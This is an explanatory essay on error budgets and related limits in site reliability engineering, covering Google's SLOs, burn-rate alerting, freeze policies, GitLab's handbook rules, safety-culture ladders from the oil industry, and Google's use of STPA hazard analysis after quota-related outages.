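# Error budgets and similar limits: trading development speed against reliability, from web services to frontier AI

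## What it means to set a budget for failure

An error budget is the amount of failure an organization decides in advance to tolerate over a fixed period, usually a few weeks or a quarter. The best-known version is the one Google uses for web services. The company sets a target, called the service-level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. In an example from Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, and a single outage that causes 1,500 errors uses up half of that. While some budget remains, engineers release new versions freely. Once it is gone, they stop releasing and work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

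Other industries where speed and safety conflict have similar limits. US nuclear plants have a limited time to repair equipment, rocket operators must keep the risk to the public below a ceiling, and banks limit how much their traders may put at risk. Developers of the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. These limits differ in what people count and what happens when a limit is reached, and the differences matter more as the possible harm gets worse.

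### Who wins the argument over a release

In a traditional software company, developers want to get new features to users, and a separate operations team has to respond when something breaks, even at night. Google's *Introduction* to its book on site reliability engineering (the company's name for having software engineers run its services) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. The operations team therefore handles most of the trouble from a release, while the developers get most of the credit. At the extreme, the developers would launch anything at any time, and the operations team would never change a system that works. Neither side openly takes these positions, so they argue about how much testing is enough, how often to release, and how many users should get the new version first and for how long.

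Developers also know more about how much work went into the code, while reliability engineers know more about how well the service is running. Most teams reach an informal balance, but Google's *Embracing Risk* points out that they can rarely show it is the right one, and that it may reflect little more than who negotiates better.

A rule that both sides accept beforehand helps because nobody yet knows whose release it will delay. A developer who would fight a freeze the day before a launch may find the same freeze reasonable three months earlier.

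### Budgets, gates, caps and stop authority

Four devices can settle such arguments, and a company may well use several of them at once.

An error budget is meant to be spent. Google wants a service to beat its target only slightly, because a large surplus of reliability means the team could have shipped more. Past failures determine whether a team may ship its next release, regardless of how risky that release is. A team with a full budget may therefore ship something reckless, while a team with an empty one has to hold back a harmless improvement.

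A release gate requires each change to meet some condition before it goes to more users. Operations teams have long used launch reviews this way, sometimes with a separate check for every problem that ever caused an outage. How well a gate works depends on how it defines the changes that must pass through it. Google describes developers responding to launch reviews with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" (switching on code that is already in place) and "cherrypicks" (copying single changes into an existing release), or by splitting up the product so that fewer features need a review.

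With a cap, less is always better. Google caps the time its reliability engineers spend on tickets, on-call duty and manual chores at 50%, and hopes the real figure will be far lower. It tracks their hours, and when a team goes over, managers hand bugs and on-call shifts back to the developers until the load drops. In practice, "never exceed" means that somebody notices the excess and has a way to reduce it. That is fine for working hours, but it would be little use where a single breach is a disaster.

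Stop authority belongs to a named person, who may halt work before any error limit is reached. Google gives the example of an address-book application that starts showing one user's private contacts to another. A few such errors would use very little of an error budget, but Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers find the fault, so someone must have the power to order a shutdown.

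Each of these devices needs a measurable loss, a limit agreed on beforehand, a consequence that follows automatically, and someone able to enforce it. Stop authority can work with the roughest measurement, since a person may act on a single alarming report. The consequence can be automatic even if people carry it out. Under the rule in *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), written for an imaginary game service, if the service has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes except the most urgent fixes and security fixes, without having to argue the matter again. If people disagree about the calculation or what the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides.

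Error budgets look most fragile when they have to be enforced. Google concedes that developers may not accept a freeze unless their own management orders it. In larger organizations, the product manager normally owns the limit and also answers for new features, and a team that has trouble launching may choose to loosen its target. For a web service, loosening the target is a fair business decision about what users will tolerate, but it would be much harder to defend in a company whose failures affect people who never agreed to the target.

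### How often, how bad, and whether anyone can undo it

An error count is a good measure of harm only when the errors are roughly alike. The usual way to compare unlike failures is to multiply the frequency of each kind by its severity and add up the results:

expected harm per month = (frequency₁ × severity₁) + (frequency₂ × severity₂) + …

Suppose a service has 1,000 small failures a month, each costing $1, and a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of a failure costing $1 million. Both kinds of failure add $1,000 a month to expected losses. The small failures show up on a chart within hours, but there is about an 89% chance (0.999 to the power of 120) that the large one won't happen in ten years. The team could stay within its budget for the whole decade and learn almost nothing about half of its expected losses.

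Google's standard measure, the share of requests that succeed, gives every request the same weight. The company admits that not all requests are equal but calls the measure a reasonable approximation in many cases. A profile picture that fails to load and a leaked address book might each count as one error. The leak might not count at all, because the server returned an answer.

Oil companies have tried to account for severity as well as frequency. Hudson, who studied Shell's safety systems from Leiden University, describes the company's risk grid in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*. One axis measures severity, from no injury to multiple deaths, and the other measures frequency, from "never heard of in industry" to several times a year at a single location. An accident with multiple deaths rates as medium risk even if nobody in the industry has heard of one like it, and so does a major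 injury that happens several times a year somewhere in the company. The grid therefore takes severity into account even when there is no record of such an accident.

However, Hudson also says that companies may group very rare hazards with nonexistent ones and ignore them. His example is hippopotamuses, which were actually listed in the hazard register but are not much of a concern in a Norwegian fjord. The rule is sensible in that case, but it works less well for a hazard that is both rare and enormous, or one that only seems rare because the dangerous activity is new.

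It also matters whether anyone can make the loss good. Google calculates that for a service earning $1 million, improving availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, and that the company should pay for the improvement only if it costs less. This calculation works because each failed request just loses some revenue. Contracts with business customers can also provide for penalties when the service misses its target, so the customer gets something back. A service can make up for losses like these in a better quarter.

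Better reliability next quarter can't make up for a death, and a company can't recall private data once strangers have seen it. Google exempts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes from its rule that 100% is the wrong reliability target. Hudson notes that a business can put off other problems and fix them afterwards, but in safety "these luxuries do not exist." People who reset a budget every few weeks are assuming that there will be another period in which to do better, and that those who bore the loss will still be around for it.

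### The safety culture ladder

Even a well-designed limit depends on what people do with the numbers, and organizations differ widely in this. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted them into three types by how they handle unwelcome information. Messengers are "shot" in pathological organizations, tolerated in bureaucratic ones, and trained in generative ones. Hudson, working on the oil and gas industry with Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and other colleagues, turned these types into a five-step ladder by adding reactive and proactive steps and renaming the bureaucratic step "calculative." The *Manchester Patient Safety Framework* (2012), a version for health care, gives the pathological attitude as "Why do we need to waste our time on patient safety issues?"

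An organization's response to a near miss, an event that could have done harm but didn't, shows its level more clearly than its response to an accident, because almost every organization does something after an accident. *A guide to selecting appropriate tools to improve HSE culture* (2010), from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers, describes how organizations at each level of health, safety and environment (HSE) culture treat near misses.

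| Step | Attitude | What the organization does after a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Safety is an obstacle; the aim is to avoid getting caught | Finds someone to blame, sometimes the person who reported it, and looks no further |
| Reactive | Safety matters once there has been an accident | Very little, since there is no injury or damage to justify the expense |
| Calculative | Systems and data keep hazards under control | Records it and adds it to the statistics; studies it in depth only if it could easily have been severe |
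| Proactive | There are still problems to find | Looks for the root cause, even of a minor event, and uses the answer to set targets |
| Generative | Safety is part of how everyone works | Hears about it openly from the staff, who have the power to fix the problem themselves |

For a fast-moving developer, the important difference is between a calculative and a proactive safety culture. It can be hard to see from outside because both have procedures, audits and charts. According to the Energy Institute's *What is safety culture?*, a proactive organization has begun to move from managing what went wrong in the past to preventing what might go wrong next.

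Hudson, in *Safety Culture*, a paper for a 1999 workshop, argues that a company can't jump straight from reactive to proactive, because proactive organizations rely on systems that they build at the calculative step. He says this "appears logical, at least," and the claim has little support beyond that. The evidence that climbing the ladder prevents accidents is also fairly weak. Hudson shows injury rates at Shell and across the oil industry falling after 1985, but says that one can infer the effect of safety management systems from such a graph, not prove it. Woodier's doctoral thesis on near misses in health care, which drew on 233 articles from several industries, reported an absence of evidence that learning had improved patient safety. The ladder is more useful for describing organizations than for predicting their accident rates.

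### Proactive, or satisfied with the numbers

A reactive developer waits for an accident before taking more care, because until then caution slows work down and carelessness seems to have no consequences. With an error budget, every small failure uses up some of the freedom to ship, which developers already care about. Google says that when a budget is nearly gone, the developers themselves push for more testing or slower releases, because they don't want to stall their own launch. They are then responding to a series of minor failures before anything serious has happened, and nobody had to persuade them to care about safety in the abstract.

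An error budget helps prevent serious accidents to the extent that they share causes with the small failures it counts. If sloppy testing causes both, a team that tests more to protect its budget also lowers the risk of a serious accident. But if the accident would have a different cause, the extra testing improves the team's error rate without making the accident less likely.

A true near miss may also use up none of the error budget. Thurgood's policy allows a team to keep working on new features when miscategorized errors used up the budget and no users were affected. That makes sense for a game, where the point is to protect players from bad service, but a proactive organization would still want to know what nearly happened. Google encourages its engineers to write up incidents that set off no alarm, since these probably reveal a gap in the monitoring, but a team could keep to its error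 budget without doing this.

The calculative trap is easy to fall into from here. Google warns that unless everyone concerned has approved the target, and the organization has committed itself in writing to act on the budget, the SLO will be just another performance indicator. The charts would look the same either way. Hudson's description of calculative companies has managers "playing with numbers" and believing that the company is doing well in spite of evidence to the contrary. He also gives an example of how numbers can improve by themselves. At one oil company, a considerable part of the fall in injuries that cost working days came from moving injured people onto restricted work, where they no longer counted as absent. (He adds that attitudes to safety did shift a good deal over the years all the same.)

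If Hudson is right about the order of the steps, a reactive company that adopts a budget and becomes calculative has made progress, and it could hardly become proactive without a step like this. The danger is that it stays calculative, a step Hudson finds comfortable and hard to leave. He thinks success makes this worse, because once results improve, managers decide they have solved the problem and drop the practices that improved them. A long period with plenty of error budget left over is a success of this kind.

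## Google's error budgets

In 2003 Ben Treynor Sloss joined Google to run a "Production Team" of seven engineers. He had previously worked only in software engineering, and by Google's account he set up the team the way he would have wanted it to work if he were a member. He looked for people who could write software and would soon get bored repeating a task by hand. The team grew into Google's site reliability engineering organization, and the error budget is one of the rules it developed over the following years.

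Sloss wanted to get away from the long checklists that operations teams make developers complete before a launch. As he explained to Murphy in *In Conversation*, his reliability engineers were badly placed to judge a release because they generally didn't know how risky a feature was, who had written it or how well anyone had tested it. So he had them follow a deliberately crude rule instead of judging each release. As long as the service met its target, they assumed that the developers were making good decisions and let them launch whatever they wanted. Once it missed the target, they stopped all releases, because they still couldn't tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones.

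He hadn't expected developers to press each other for more testing. Several small teams often share one service, and one team's badly tested feature can use up the budget and block another team's launch a week later. The second team therefore has a reason to ask their shared manager for more testing before the feature launches. Developers also know far more about each other's work than the reliability engineers do, so they are better able to argue about how much testing it needs.

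### Why the target isn't 100%

An error budget requires a reliability target below 100%, since a 100% target allows no failures. Google sets a lower target mainly because users can't tell the difference between perfect and nearly perfect reliability. Someone whose phone works 99% of the time won't notice whether the service behind it works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Google measured the typical error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. If a service fails less often than that, users can't tell its failures from those of their own connection.

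Google has also found that, close to 100% reliability, an improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before it, partly because it needs spare machines and partly because it takes engineers away from building other things. A service that must never fail also can't be changed, because any new feature, security patch or hardware upgrade might break it.

Google adds that a team with a 100% reliability target only has time to react. Every error breaches the target, so the engineers go from one error to the next and never get to the work that would prevent them. This seems right for a service that produces small errors all day, though it goes against the intuition that a stricter target makes people more careful.

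The argument is weaker when people depend on a system directly, without something less reliable in between, such as a network, to hide its failures. A pacemaker is one example. Google's own services can also cause losses that nobody would accept, however rare, and the company later added a separate method for those. For other failures, Sloss (2017), in *Tenets of SRE*, calls an outage "an expected part of the process of innovation."

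### From indicator to budget

The calculation starts with a service-level indicator, a measure of how well the service works. Google recommends dividing the number of good events by the total number of events, so that 0% means nothing works and 100% means nothing is broken. A good event might be a request that gets an answer, a page that loads in under 100 milliseconds, or a search that covers the whole index.

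Engineers then have to decide where to measure reliability, and their choice affects the result. Server logs are easy to use, but they omit requests that never reached the server. Code running in the user's browser gives a much closer measure of what the user experiences, but it needs its own reliable reporting system.

The service-level objective sets a target for the indicator over a period. In an example from Google's workbook, a mobile game received 3,663,253 requests in four weeks and answered 97.123% of them successfully. Its engineers round this down and propose a target of 97%, which would allow 109,897 failures. The game already meets this target because the target was based on its own record. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter in an earlier Google book, advises against choosing targets this way, because a team may commit to a level it can sustain only by heroic effort. The workbook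 accepts current performance as a first guess if the team has a good process for revising the target.

The error budget is whatever the objective leaves over. For a service with a 99.9% objective and 1,000,000 requests in four weeks:

error budget = (1 − 0.999) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 errors

Teams can also express an error budget as time. Thirty days have 43,200 minutes, so a 0.1% budget allows about 43 minutes of complete outage, or 86 minutes during which half of all requests fail. Counting minutes and counting requests give the same result only if traffic is steady, because an outage at four in the morning affects fewer requests than an equally long one at noon. Google prefers to count requests because its services run in many places at once and are nearly always working somewhere.

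Routine errors use up part of the budget, which leaves less for new releases. If the service fails 0.05% of requests on an ordinary day, it uses half of its budget before anyone changes anything. Sloss saw this as a useful incentive, since developers who want room for risky launches have a reason to fix routine errors.

### A bad release

Suppose this service gets about 1,500 requests an hour, and a new version makes one in ten fail. That is about 150 errors an hour, so a full budget of 1,000 errors would last a little under seven hours.

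Engineers measure this speed by the burn rate, the current error rate divided by the rate the objective allows. Here it is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100. At a burn rate of 1, the service would use up its budget exactly at the end of the period.

The burn rate also determines who is alerted and how urgently. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* calculates that if an alert goes off whenever errors pass 0.1% for ten minutes, engineers could get 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet the objective. A single high threshold, however, can miss serious problems. With an alert set at a burn rate of 36, a service could burn at 35 and use up a month's budget in 20.5 hours without triggering it. Google therefore suggests using several thresholds at once, as shown below for a 99.9% objective over 30 days.

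| Budget used | Burn rate | Error rate | Budget would last | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in one hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | About 2 days | Page an engineer immediately |
| 5% in six hours | 6 | 0.6% | 5 days | Page an engineer immediately |
| 10% in three days | 1 | 0.1% | 30 days | Open a ticket for the next working day |

On that Tuesday, the average error rate over the past hour passes 1.44% about nine minutes after the release, when the service has made roughly 20 errors, and the engineer on call gets a page. Google also requires the error rate over the last five minutes to be above the threshold, so that the alert stops soon after somebody fixes the problem. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends rolling back the release first and looking for the cause afterwards. If the engineer restores the old version an hour after the release, the mistake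 will have caused about 150 errors and used 15% of the budget. After an hour and a half, it will have used about 22%. If nobody deals with it until the evening, it will use the whole budget.

The alerts can't protect a very strict target this way. At 99.999%, a complete outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems collect their next measurement. Google concludes that the only defense is to design the system so that a complete outage is very unlikely. For instance, if a new version goes to only 1% of users first and fails for all of them, the budget lasts 43 minutes instead of 26 seconds.

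Error budgets also work badly for services that get few requests. A service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% objective is allowed seven failures in 30 days. One failed request uses 13.9% of the budget and sets off the most urgent alert, even if the cause is trivial. Google suggests sending artificial requests, combining several small services into one measurement, or lowering the target. Artificial requests may succeed, however, while real users are getting errors. Error budgets suit services that fail often and in small ways, because engineers can learn a lot from those failures about the next failure.

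### What the example policy requires

A separate policy, not the budget itself, sets out what a team must do when the budget is spent. Thurgood's example for an imaginary game is the fullest version that Google has published. The game's developers release new server code every day and new versions of the app every week. Once the budget is spent, a freeze stops both kinds of release and any changes to data, except for security fixes and fixes for problems so urgent that everyone drops whatever they are doing.

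The freeze applies whatever caused the errors, but the cause affects what the developers do in the meantime. They must work on reliability if their own code or a procedural mistake used up the budget, or if an investigation finds a way to make the game less dependent on another system. They may keep building features, but not release them, if the cause was a company-wide network problem, a load test, or a service whose own team has already frozen its releases. Thurgood says the policy isn't meant as a punishment, and that it gives teams permission to focus on reliability when the data show it's needed.

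A second rule takes effect much earlier. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, with at least one top-priority task to address the root cause. On that Tuesday, 20% is 200 errors, so an engineer would stay below the limit by rolling back within an hour but not by taking 90 minutes. If one type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, fixing it becomes a top priority in the next quarter's plan. The 20% thresholds are the most proactive part of the policy because they require the team to find and fix causes while most of the budget may still be left.

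Thurgood justifies the freeze on the grounds that changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. If that share holds for a particular service, a freeze removes the largest cause of new outages but doesn't prevent the other 30% or so, which come from things like failing hardware and surges in traffic. It also delays any improvement that isn't urgent enough for an exception.

Some teams reset their error budget on the first of each month, so the length of a release freeze depends on the date it starts. In *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) point out that a team that exceeds its budget on the first day is frozen for a month, while a team that exceeds it on the 28th may have a new budget before its next release is due. They recommend a rolling period instead, in which each bad day counts for 30 days. But one disastrous day can then stop releases for a whole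 month, which they admit may be unacceptable in practice.

Freezes also create risks. If developers keep writing features that they can't release, the changes pile up and all reach users together when the freeze ends. Google imposes freezes around Black Friday and New Year, and it expects an unusually bad week of failures after they end. Hilton and colleagues treat the freeze as a last resort for this reason. As one alternative, they suggest that a team that normally spends 5% of its time on reliability spend 50% until the service recovers.

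At least one Google team has used a looser policy than Thurgood's. In *Applying the Escalation Policy*, Tipton and Bramley (2018) imagine a service that fails half of its requests for an hour because another team released something broken. That hour uses 70% of a 30-day budget, and ordinary background errors use up the rest. Under their policy, releases continue if engineers know the cause and consider it rare or sufficiently under control. They say blocking releases only because the monthly budget is gone would go against the policy's preference for speed.

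In another scenario, a fault that nobody can explain raises the error rate to 0.15%. The reliability engineers get a ticket after about five days and ask the developers for help after seven. The first attempted fix goes out on day 16 and fails, and by then two weeks of daily releases have made it impractical to go back to the old version. The release freeze starts on day 20, and executives get involved on day 60. A rule that takes effect only when the budget runs out can be slow in such cases, because no single day is alarming but each new release makes the fault harder to undo.

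### When a service is too reliable

Google also treats the objective as something like a maximum, because each extra "nine" of availability is worth less than the last. For a service earning $1 million, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, because another 0.09% of requests succeed. The next nine adds only 0.009% and is worth $90, although it may well cost more than the previous one. This calculation leaves out any customers who meet an error and never come back. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower availability target than its products for businesses, because YouTube was growing fast and new features mattered more.

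Excess reliability can even cause outages, as Google learned from Chubby. Chubby is a lock service that programs on different machines use to coordinate, for example so that two of them don't change the same thing at once. It failed so rarely that other teams at Google built services that couldn't work without it (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020, *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*). When Chubby did go down, those services failed too, and the public noticed.

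Google's solution was to have its reliability engineers take Chubby down in a controlled outage in any quarter when no real failure had brought it below its target. Teams that depend on it too heavily then discover the problem while the engineers are ready and can end the outage.

This practice counts as proactive on the safety culture ladder, because the engineers look for a hidden weakness before it causes an accident. It also uses the surplus that might otherwise have made everyone complacent. Google can do this because a short Chubby outage does little harm, whereas most people who worry about disasters can't rehearse them by causing a small one.

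### Who can change the answer

Sloss told Murphy that his engineers had authority because the developers' side had already said what level of reliability the users needed. When the service fell below that level, nobody could change their mind and everyone had to wait, which Sloss called a physics problem.

Google's own guidance leaves the error budget open to negotiation. The product manager, the developers and the reliability engineers must all approve the objective and the policy, and any of them can reasonably argue for a looser target beforehand. But according to Google's reliability workbook, if a service has used up its budget and some of the parties don't think the policy should apply, they are supposed to go back and approve the policy again. That reopens the argument the budget was supposed to settle, when everyone knows whose launch is at stake. A separate table of suggested actions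 recommends loosening the objective when a service misses it but its customers are satisfied.

A company can also allow exceptions during a freeze. Hilton and colleagues suggest giving product managers a few "silver bullets," each of which lets them release one critical feature, for example before a big conference. Using one should be rare, and it should count as a failure that requires a postmortem. This seems better than an informal exception because it leaves a record and somebody has to explain how the company got into that position. However, it doesn't limit how dangerous the release may be.

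According to Sloss, who was on the reliability engineers' side, a few disputes at Google went up to the vice president for technical infrastructure and eventually to the chief executive. Both executives always backed the engineers, so people stopped escalating. Sloss warned that managers at other companies might not give the same support. He could also apply pressure because his engineers could transfer freely to other teams. If a service was miserable to run, he would let them leave and give the work back to the developers who had built it.

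According to Google's workbook, the chief technology officer of a small company may own the objective. Under Thurgood's policy, that person would then hear appeals about a limit they had set themselves. None of these arrangements gives anyone outside the company a say.

The count of failures can be too high or too low. In the mobile game example, the availability indicator treats only responses with a server error code as failures, so a response with the wrong high-score table counts as a success. The engineers measure correctness separately, but with hand-picked test data that may not resemble what real players see. Google recommends comparing budget losses with user complaints, and its workbook charts a service for which the two usually rise and fall together. But on one day the service lost 10% of its budget and only five people asked for help, while on another 40 people asked for help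 and it lost none of its budget.

Under Thurgood's policy, a team must work on reliability if it discovers errors that should have been counted and would have put the service over its budget. But developers who are about to launch have little reason to look for such errors, and a strong reason to challenge any that were wrongly counted. Over time this could make the official count too low even if everyone is honest.

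### GitLab's version

GitLab, a company that hosts and manages software projects, publishes its error budget rules in its staff handbook. *Engineering Error Budgets* starts from Google's idea but leaves out the automatic freeze. The objective is 99.95% over 28 days, which allows 20.16 minutes of failure. Each product team gets the same 20 minutes, regardless of its size or the complexity of its features. GitLab calculates the share of a team's operations that failed or were too slow, then converts it to minutes. A team at 99.9% has used about 40 minutes, twice its budget.

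A GitLab team that exceeds its error budget has to commit to improving reliability, and new features become "secondary." After three consecutive months over the limit, the company may restrict feature work further. GitLab's infrastructure department sets the target, and product managers are normally responsible for staying within it. At Google, product managers define the target. GitLab's arrangement makes it harder for a team to loosen its own limit when it gets in the way.

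Teams can still ask for an exception. They must describe the problem and give a date for reviewing the decision, and a senior product manager and a senior infrastructure manager must both approve the request. An important business goal can be a valid reason if the managers expect no additional risk to the site's reliability. The handbook lists one exception, for a team working on long-term changes to help the service grow. That team's target is 99.79%, which allows about 85 minutes of failure in 28 days, and a review is due by April 30, 2026. Anyone who reads the handbook can see who has a looser limit and why, which is more than most companies reveal about their exceptions.

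GitLab has also had to change which responses it counts as too slow. Its original time limit didn't suit every part of the service, so it raised the default to five seconds and let teams set their own limits for particular functions. That may have been a fair correction, but raising a limit reduces the number of recorded failures without making pages load faster.

The handbook also gives an example in which every failure has the same weight. One function handles 1,000 requests and is too slow for 500 of them. Another handles 99,000 and is too slow for 9,000. As GitLab points out, working on the second will do more for the budget. But a team that follows this advice could leave half of the first function's requests slow for months while its error budget figures improved.

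### Does it work?

Most of the case for error budgets comes from people who invented them, use them or sell tools for them. McCoy and Forsgren's report, which O'Reilly published in collaboration with Google, includes a survey of 572 professionals. Only 46% said they used service-level objectives. Among those who did, 90% took some action after missing one. But more than half rarely or never reviewed their objectives, and only 12% gave exceeding an error budget as a reason for a review.

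The survey describes what companies do, but it didn't test whether error budgets reduce outages. A test would compare similar services with and without error budgets, preferably assigned at random. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the budget from the effect of the managers who adopted it. A company whose developers will accept a freeze probably cared about reliability already. Google's success is evidence that a very reliable company can work this way, but Google also had skilled engineers, automated recovery and a chief executive who supported the rule.

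In *The One With SLOs*, an episode of Google's Prodcast, Alex Hidalgo, a former Google reliability engineer who wrote a book on service-level objectives, says that Google's first two books on reliability put far too much emphasis on the rule of shipping features while there is budget left and working on reliability when there isn't. He says the rule suited most teams at Google, but elsewhere a team may not even control the code it is responsible for running. His colleague Brian Singer adds that some companies decide they could never enforce such a rule and give up on service-level objectives altogether. Both work for Nobl9, which sells software for managing these objectives.

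Hidalgo would rather use error budgets to improve discussions and decisions. He may be right that more companies would adopt them in that form, and GitLab's practice is already closer to it. But a team that only has to discuss its budget can convince itself to go ahead with the next release, and Sloss stopped judging individual releases because those discussions went badly. Much of the original rule's value for a developer in a hurry is that it stops the launch without anyone having to win the argument.

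## Why Google added hazard analysis for losses that must never happen

Google's first book on reliability, from 2016, already described a failure that error budgets handle badly. An address-book application that leaks private contacts may record no more errors than one that fails to load some pictures. A company can lose money, trust or good publicity when a service fails, and some of these losses are very hard to measure, so Google settled on unplanned downtime as its standard measure. That measure doesn't capture the difference between the two failures, because a leak causes no downtime until somebody shuts the service down.

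In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article for the computing association USENIX, Falzone and Sloss (2024) write that error budgets, which Sloss had introduced, worked well when most products were web services that stored little between requests. Google now also has to prevent losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches and lost data, which they describe as having an error budget of zero.

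A budget of zero doesn't work, however, since calculating its burn rate would mean dividing by zero. Taken literally, the usual rule would also permit every release until the first leak, then freeze them all too late to prevent it. Jeffrey Snover, an engineer who came to Google from Microsoft, says in the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that Sloss recruited him to work on this problem. Sloss wanted to balance reliability and innovation without incurring the loss.

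### Accidents without a broken part

Google has traditionally found hazards by studying its failures. After an outage, engineers write a postmortem and ask what would prevent all outages of that kind. Falzone and Sloss point out that this works when there are plenty of failures to learn from, but engineers work hard to prevent them. For example, a company that has never leaked its customers' contacts has no such leak to study.

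They also object to explaining an outage as a chain of failures that leads back to a root cause. The chain could start when the servers went down, when somebody changed a limit, when a programmer introduced a bug, or when the company first automated the work. Whichever starting point engineers choose, they tend to fix that part and leave whatever could cause the same problem elsewhere.

Google adopted an alternative that Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, developed in the early 2000s. Her System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats an accident as a loss of control over a system, which can happen even when every part works correctly. On Google's podcast, Theo Klein, a reliability engineer for Google Maps, gives the example of a butter knife and an electrical outlet. The knife is sturdy and the outlet reliably supplies power, but putting the knife into the outlet is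 dangerous.

A controller in this sense needs four things, which Leveson took from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby: a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of how the system behaves, and a way to observe its state. A home thermostat has a target temperature, a switch for the boiler, a built-in assumption that running the boiler warms the house, and a thermometer. If someone puts a hot lamp under it, all of these parts still work, but the house stays cold because the thermometer is measuring the lamp's heat. A controller can also be a person or an organization.

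Hazard analysis aims to keep the system out of hazard states. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's environment. *Thoughts on STAMP* (Surfing Complexity, 2020), a software engineer's report on a workshop at MIT, gives the example of a self-driving car that follows the car ahead too closely. The self-driving car's designer can't control whether the other driver brakes, but can make the car keep its distance. A hazard state may last for weeks before anything goes wrong, which gives engineers time to notice it and end it.

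### Four ways an action can be unsafe

Engineers look for hazard states with a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which needs only paper, a pencil and people who know the system. They first list the losses they won't accept and the hazard states that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. A typical diagram at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, according to Holthaus in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. The engineers then ask when each action in the diagram would be unsafe, and finally how each unsafe action could happen.

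There are only four kinds of unsafe action. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) uses the example of rolling back a faulty release.

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | The engineer leaves a version running while it returns errors |
| Someone takes a wrong or inadequate action | The engineer goes back to a version that no longer works with the rest of the system |
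| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The engineer rolls back too late, after the errors have begun |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The engineer keeps the old version running after it starts returning errors as well |

For each unsafe action, the team looks for causes in the decision, the feedback, the path the command takes, and the system that receives it. Suppose the engineer should roll back a release but doesn't. Developers and reliability engineers may share on-call duty and each expect the other to handle the alert. The alert may go to the wrong group. If somebody orders the rollback, it may wait behind ordinary releases because the release system gives emergencies no priority. Or it may arrive but fail because another team has switched off a service that the old version needs. None of these weaknesses would use any error budget until a release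 went wrong.

### The quota cut of 2021

Falzone and Sloss apply the method to an outage at Google in 2021. Google gives some internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than it has. This makes better use of the machines, but too small a quota would be unsafe. The analysis therefore includes a safety requirement that the rightsizer must never cut a quota below what the service needs.

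A service could still end up with too little quota in several ways. The rightsizer's logic might be faulty, its information might be wrong or missing, its command might never reach the quota system, or the quota system might mishandle the command. Engineers had examined the logic closely, but they understood less well how Google calculated a service's current usage, which involved several data collectors and some tricky steps to combine their results. If that figure was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and cut the quota to match.

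In 2021 this happened to a critical service. The rightsizer received incorrect usage data and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the cut for several weeks to give people time to intervene, but it didn't warn anyone. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same case, with a delay of 30 days. He says there were indicators of the coming cut, but no engineer was monitoring them.

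An error budget would probably have looked normal during those weeks, because the service still had the resources it needed under the old quota. If it had a 99.9% objective and failed 0.05% of requests on an ordinary day, its burn rate would have stayed at 0.5 and its developers could have kept releasing new versions. On the day of the quota cut, a complete outage would have raised the burn rate to 1,000 and used the remaining half of a 30-day budget in about 22 minutes.

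An automatic check might also have missed the problem if it had relied on the same usage data, because the new quota matched that data. Telling the people who ran the service might have been enough, since they would probably have known how busy it was.

A very similar fault had caused a more public outage in December 2020, when Gmail, YouTube and other services went down. Google traced it to the system that identifies users, as Bergen and Grant (2020), in *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system*, reported. In an explanation that SecurityWeek quoted, Google said that parts of an old quota system had wrongly reported this service's usage as zero. A grace period delayed the effect, and when it ended, automated systems cut the quota. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they didn't cover a single service that reported no load at all. (Falzone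 and Sloss may be describing this outage, although they give a different year.)

### Does the method find what matters?

The quota case is easier to analyze in hindsight, so a better example is Google's system for marking closed roads on Google Maps, which engineers had designed but not yet built. The program would compare each new list of closures with the previous one and add whatever was new. Klein and the developers noticed that if one addition failed, the next comparison would find no difference and the program would never retry it. Google Maps might then route drivers onto a road closed for a parade. An error budget might count this as one failed request, no matter how long the map stayed wrong.

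Five engineers spent a total of about 27 hours on this analysis, Klein told Google's podcast. In that time they found seven design flaws and fixed them, which was quick because they only had to rewrite a design document. For some of Google's most complex systems, Falzone and Sloss report hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of effects, and each analysis took a few engineer-weeks. These results are Google's own account, and Falzone and Sloss don't say how many of the scenarios would have caused serious outages or whether the analyzed systems now fail less often.

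STPA has not ended outages of this kind. Google Cloud's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) describes a three-hour worldwide outage on June 12, 2025, five years after Google first used STPA. An invalid automated quota update caused it. Either engineers had not yet applied STPA to that system, despite its familiar weakness, or they had applied it and had missed the problem or not yet fixed it.

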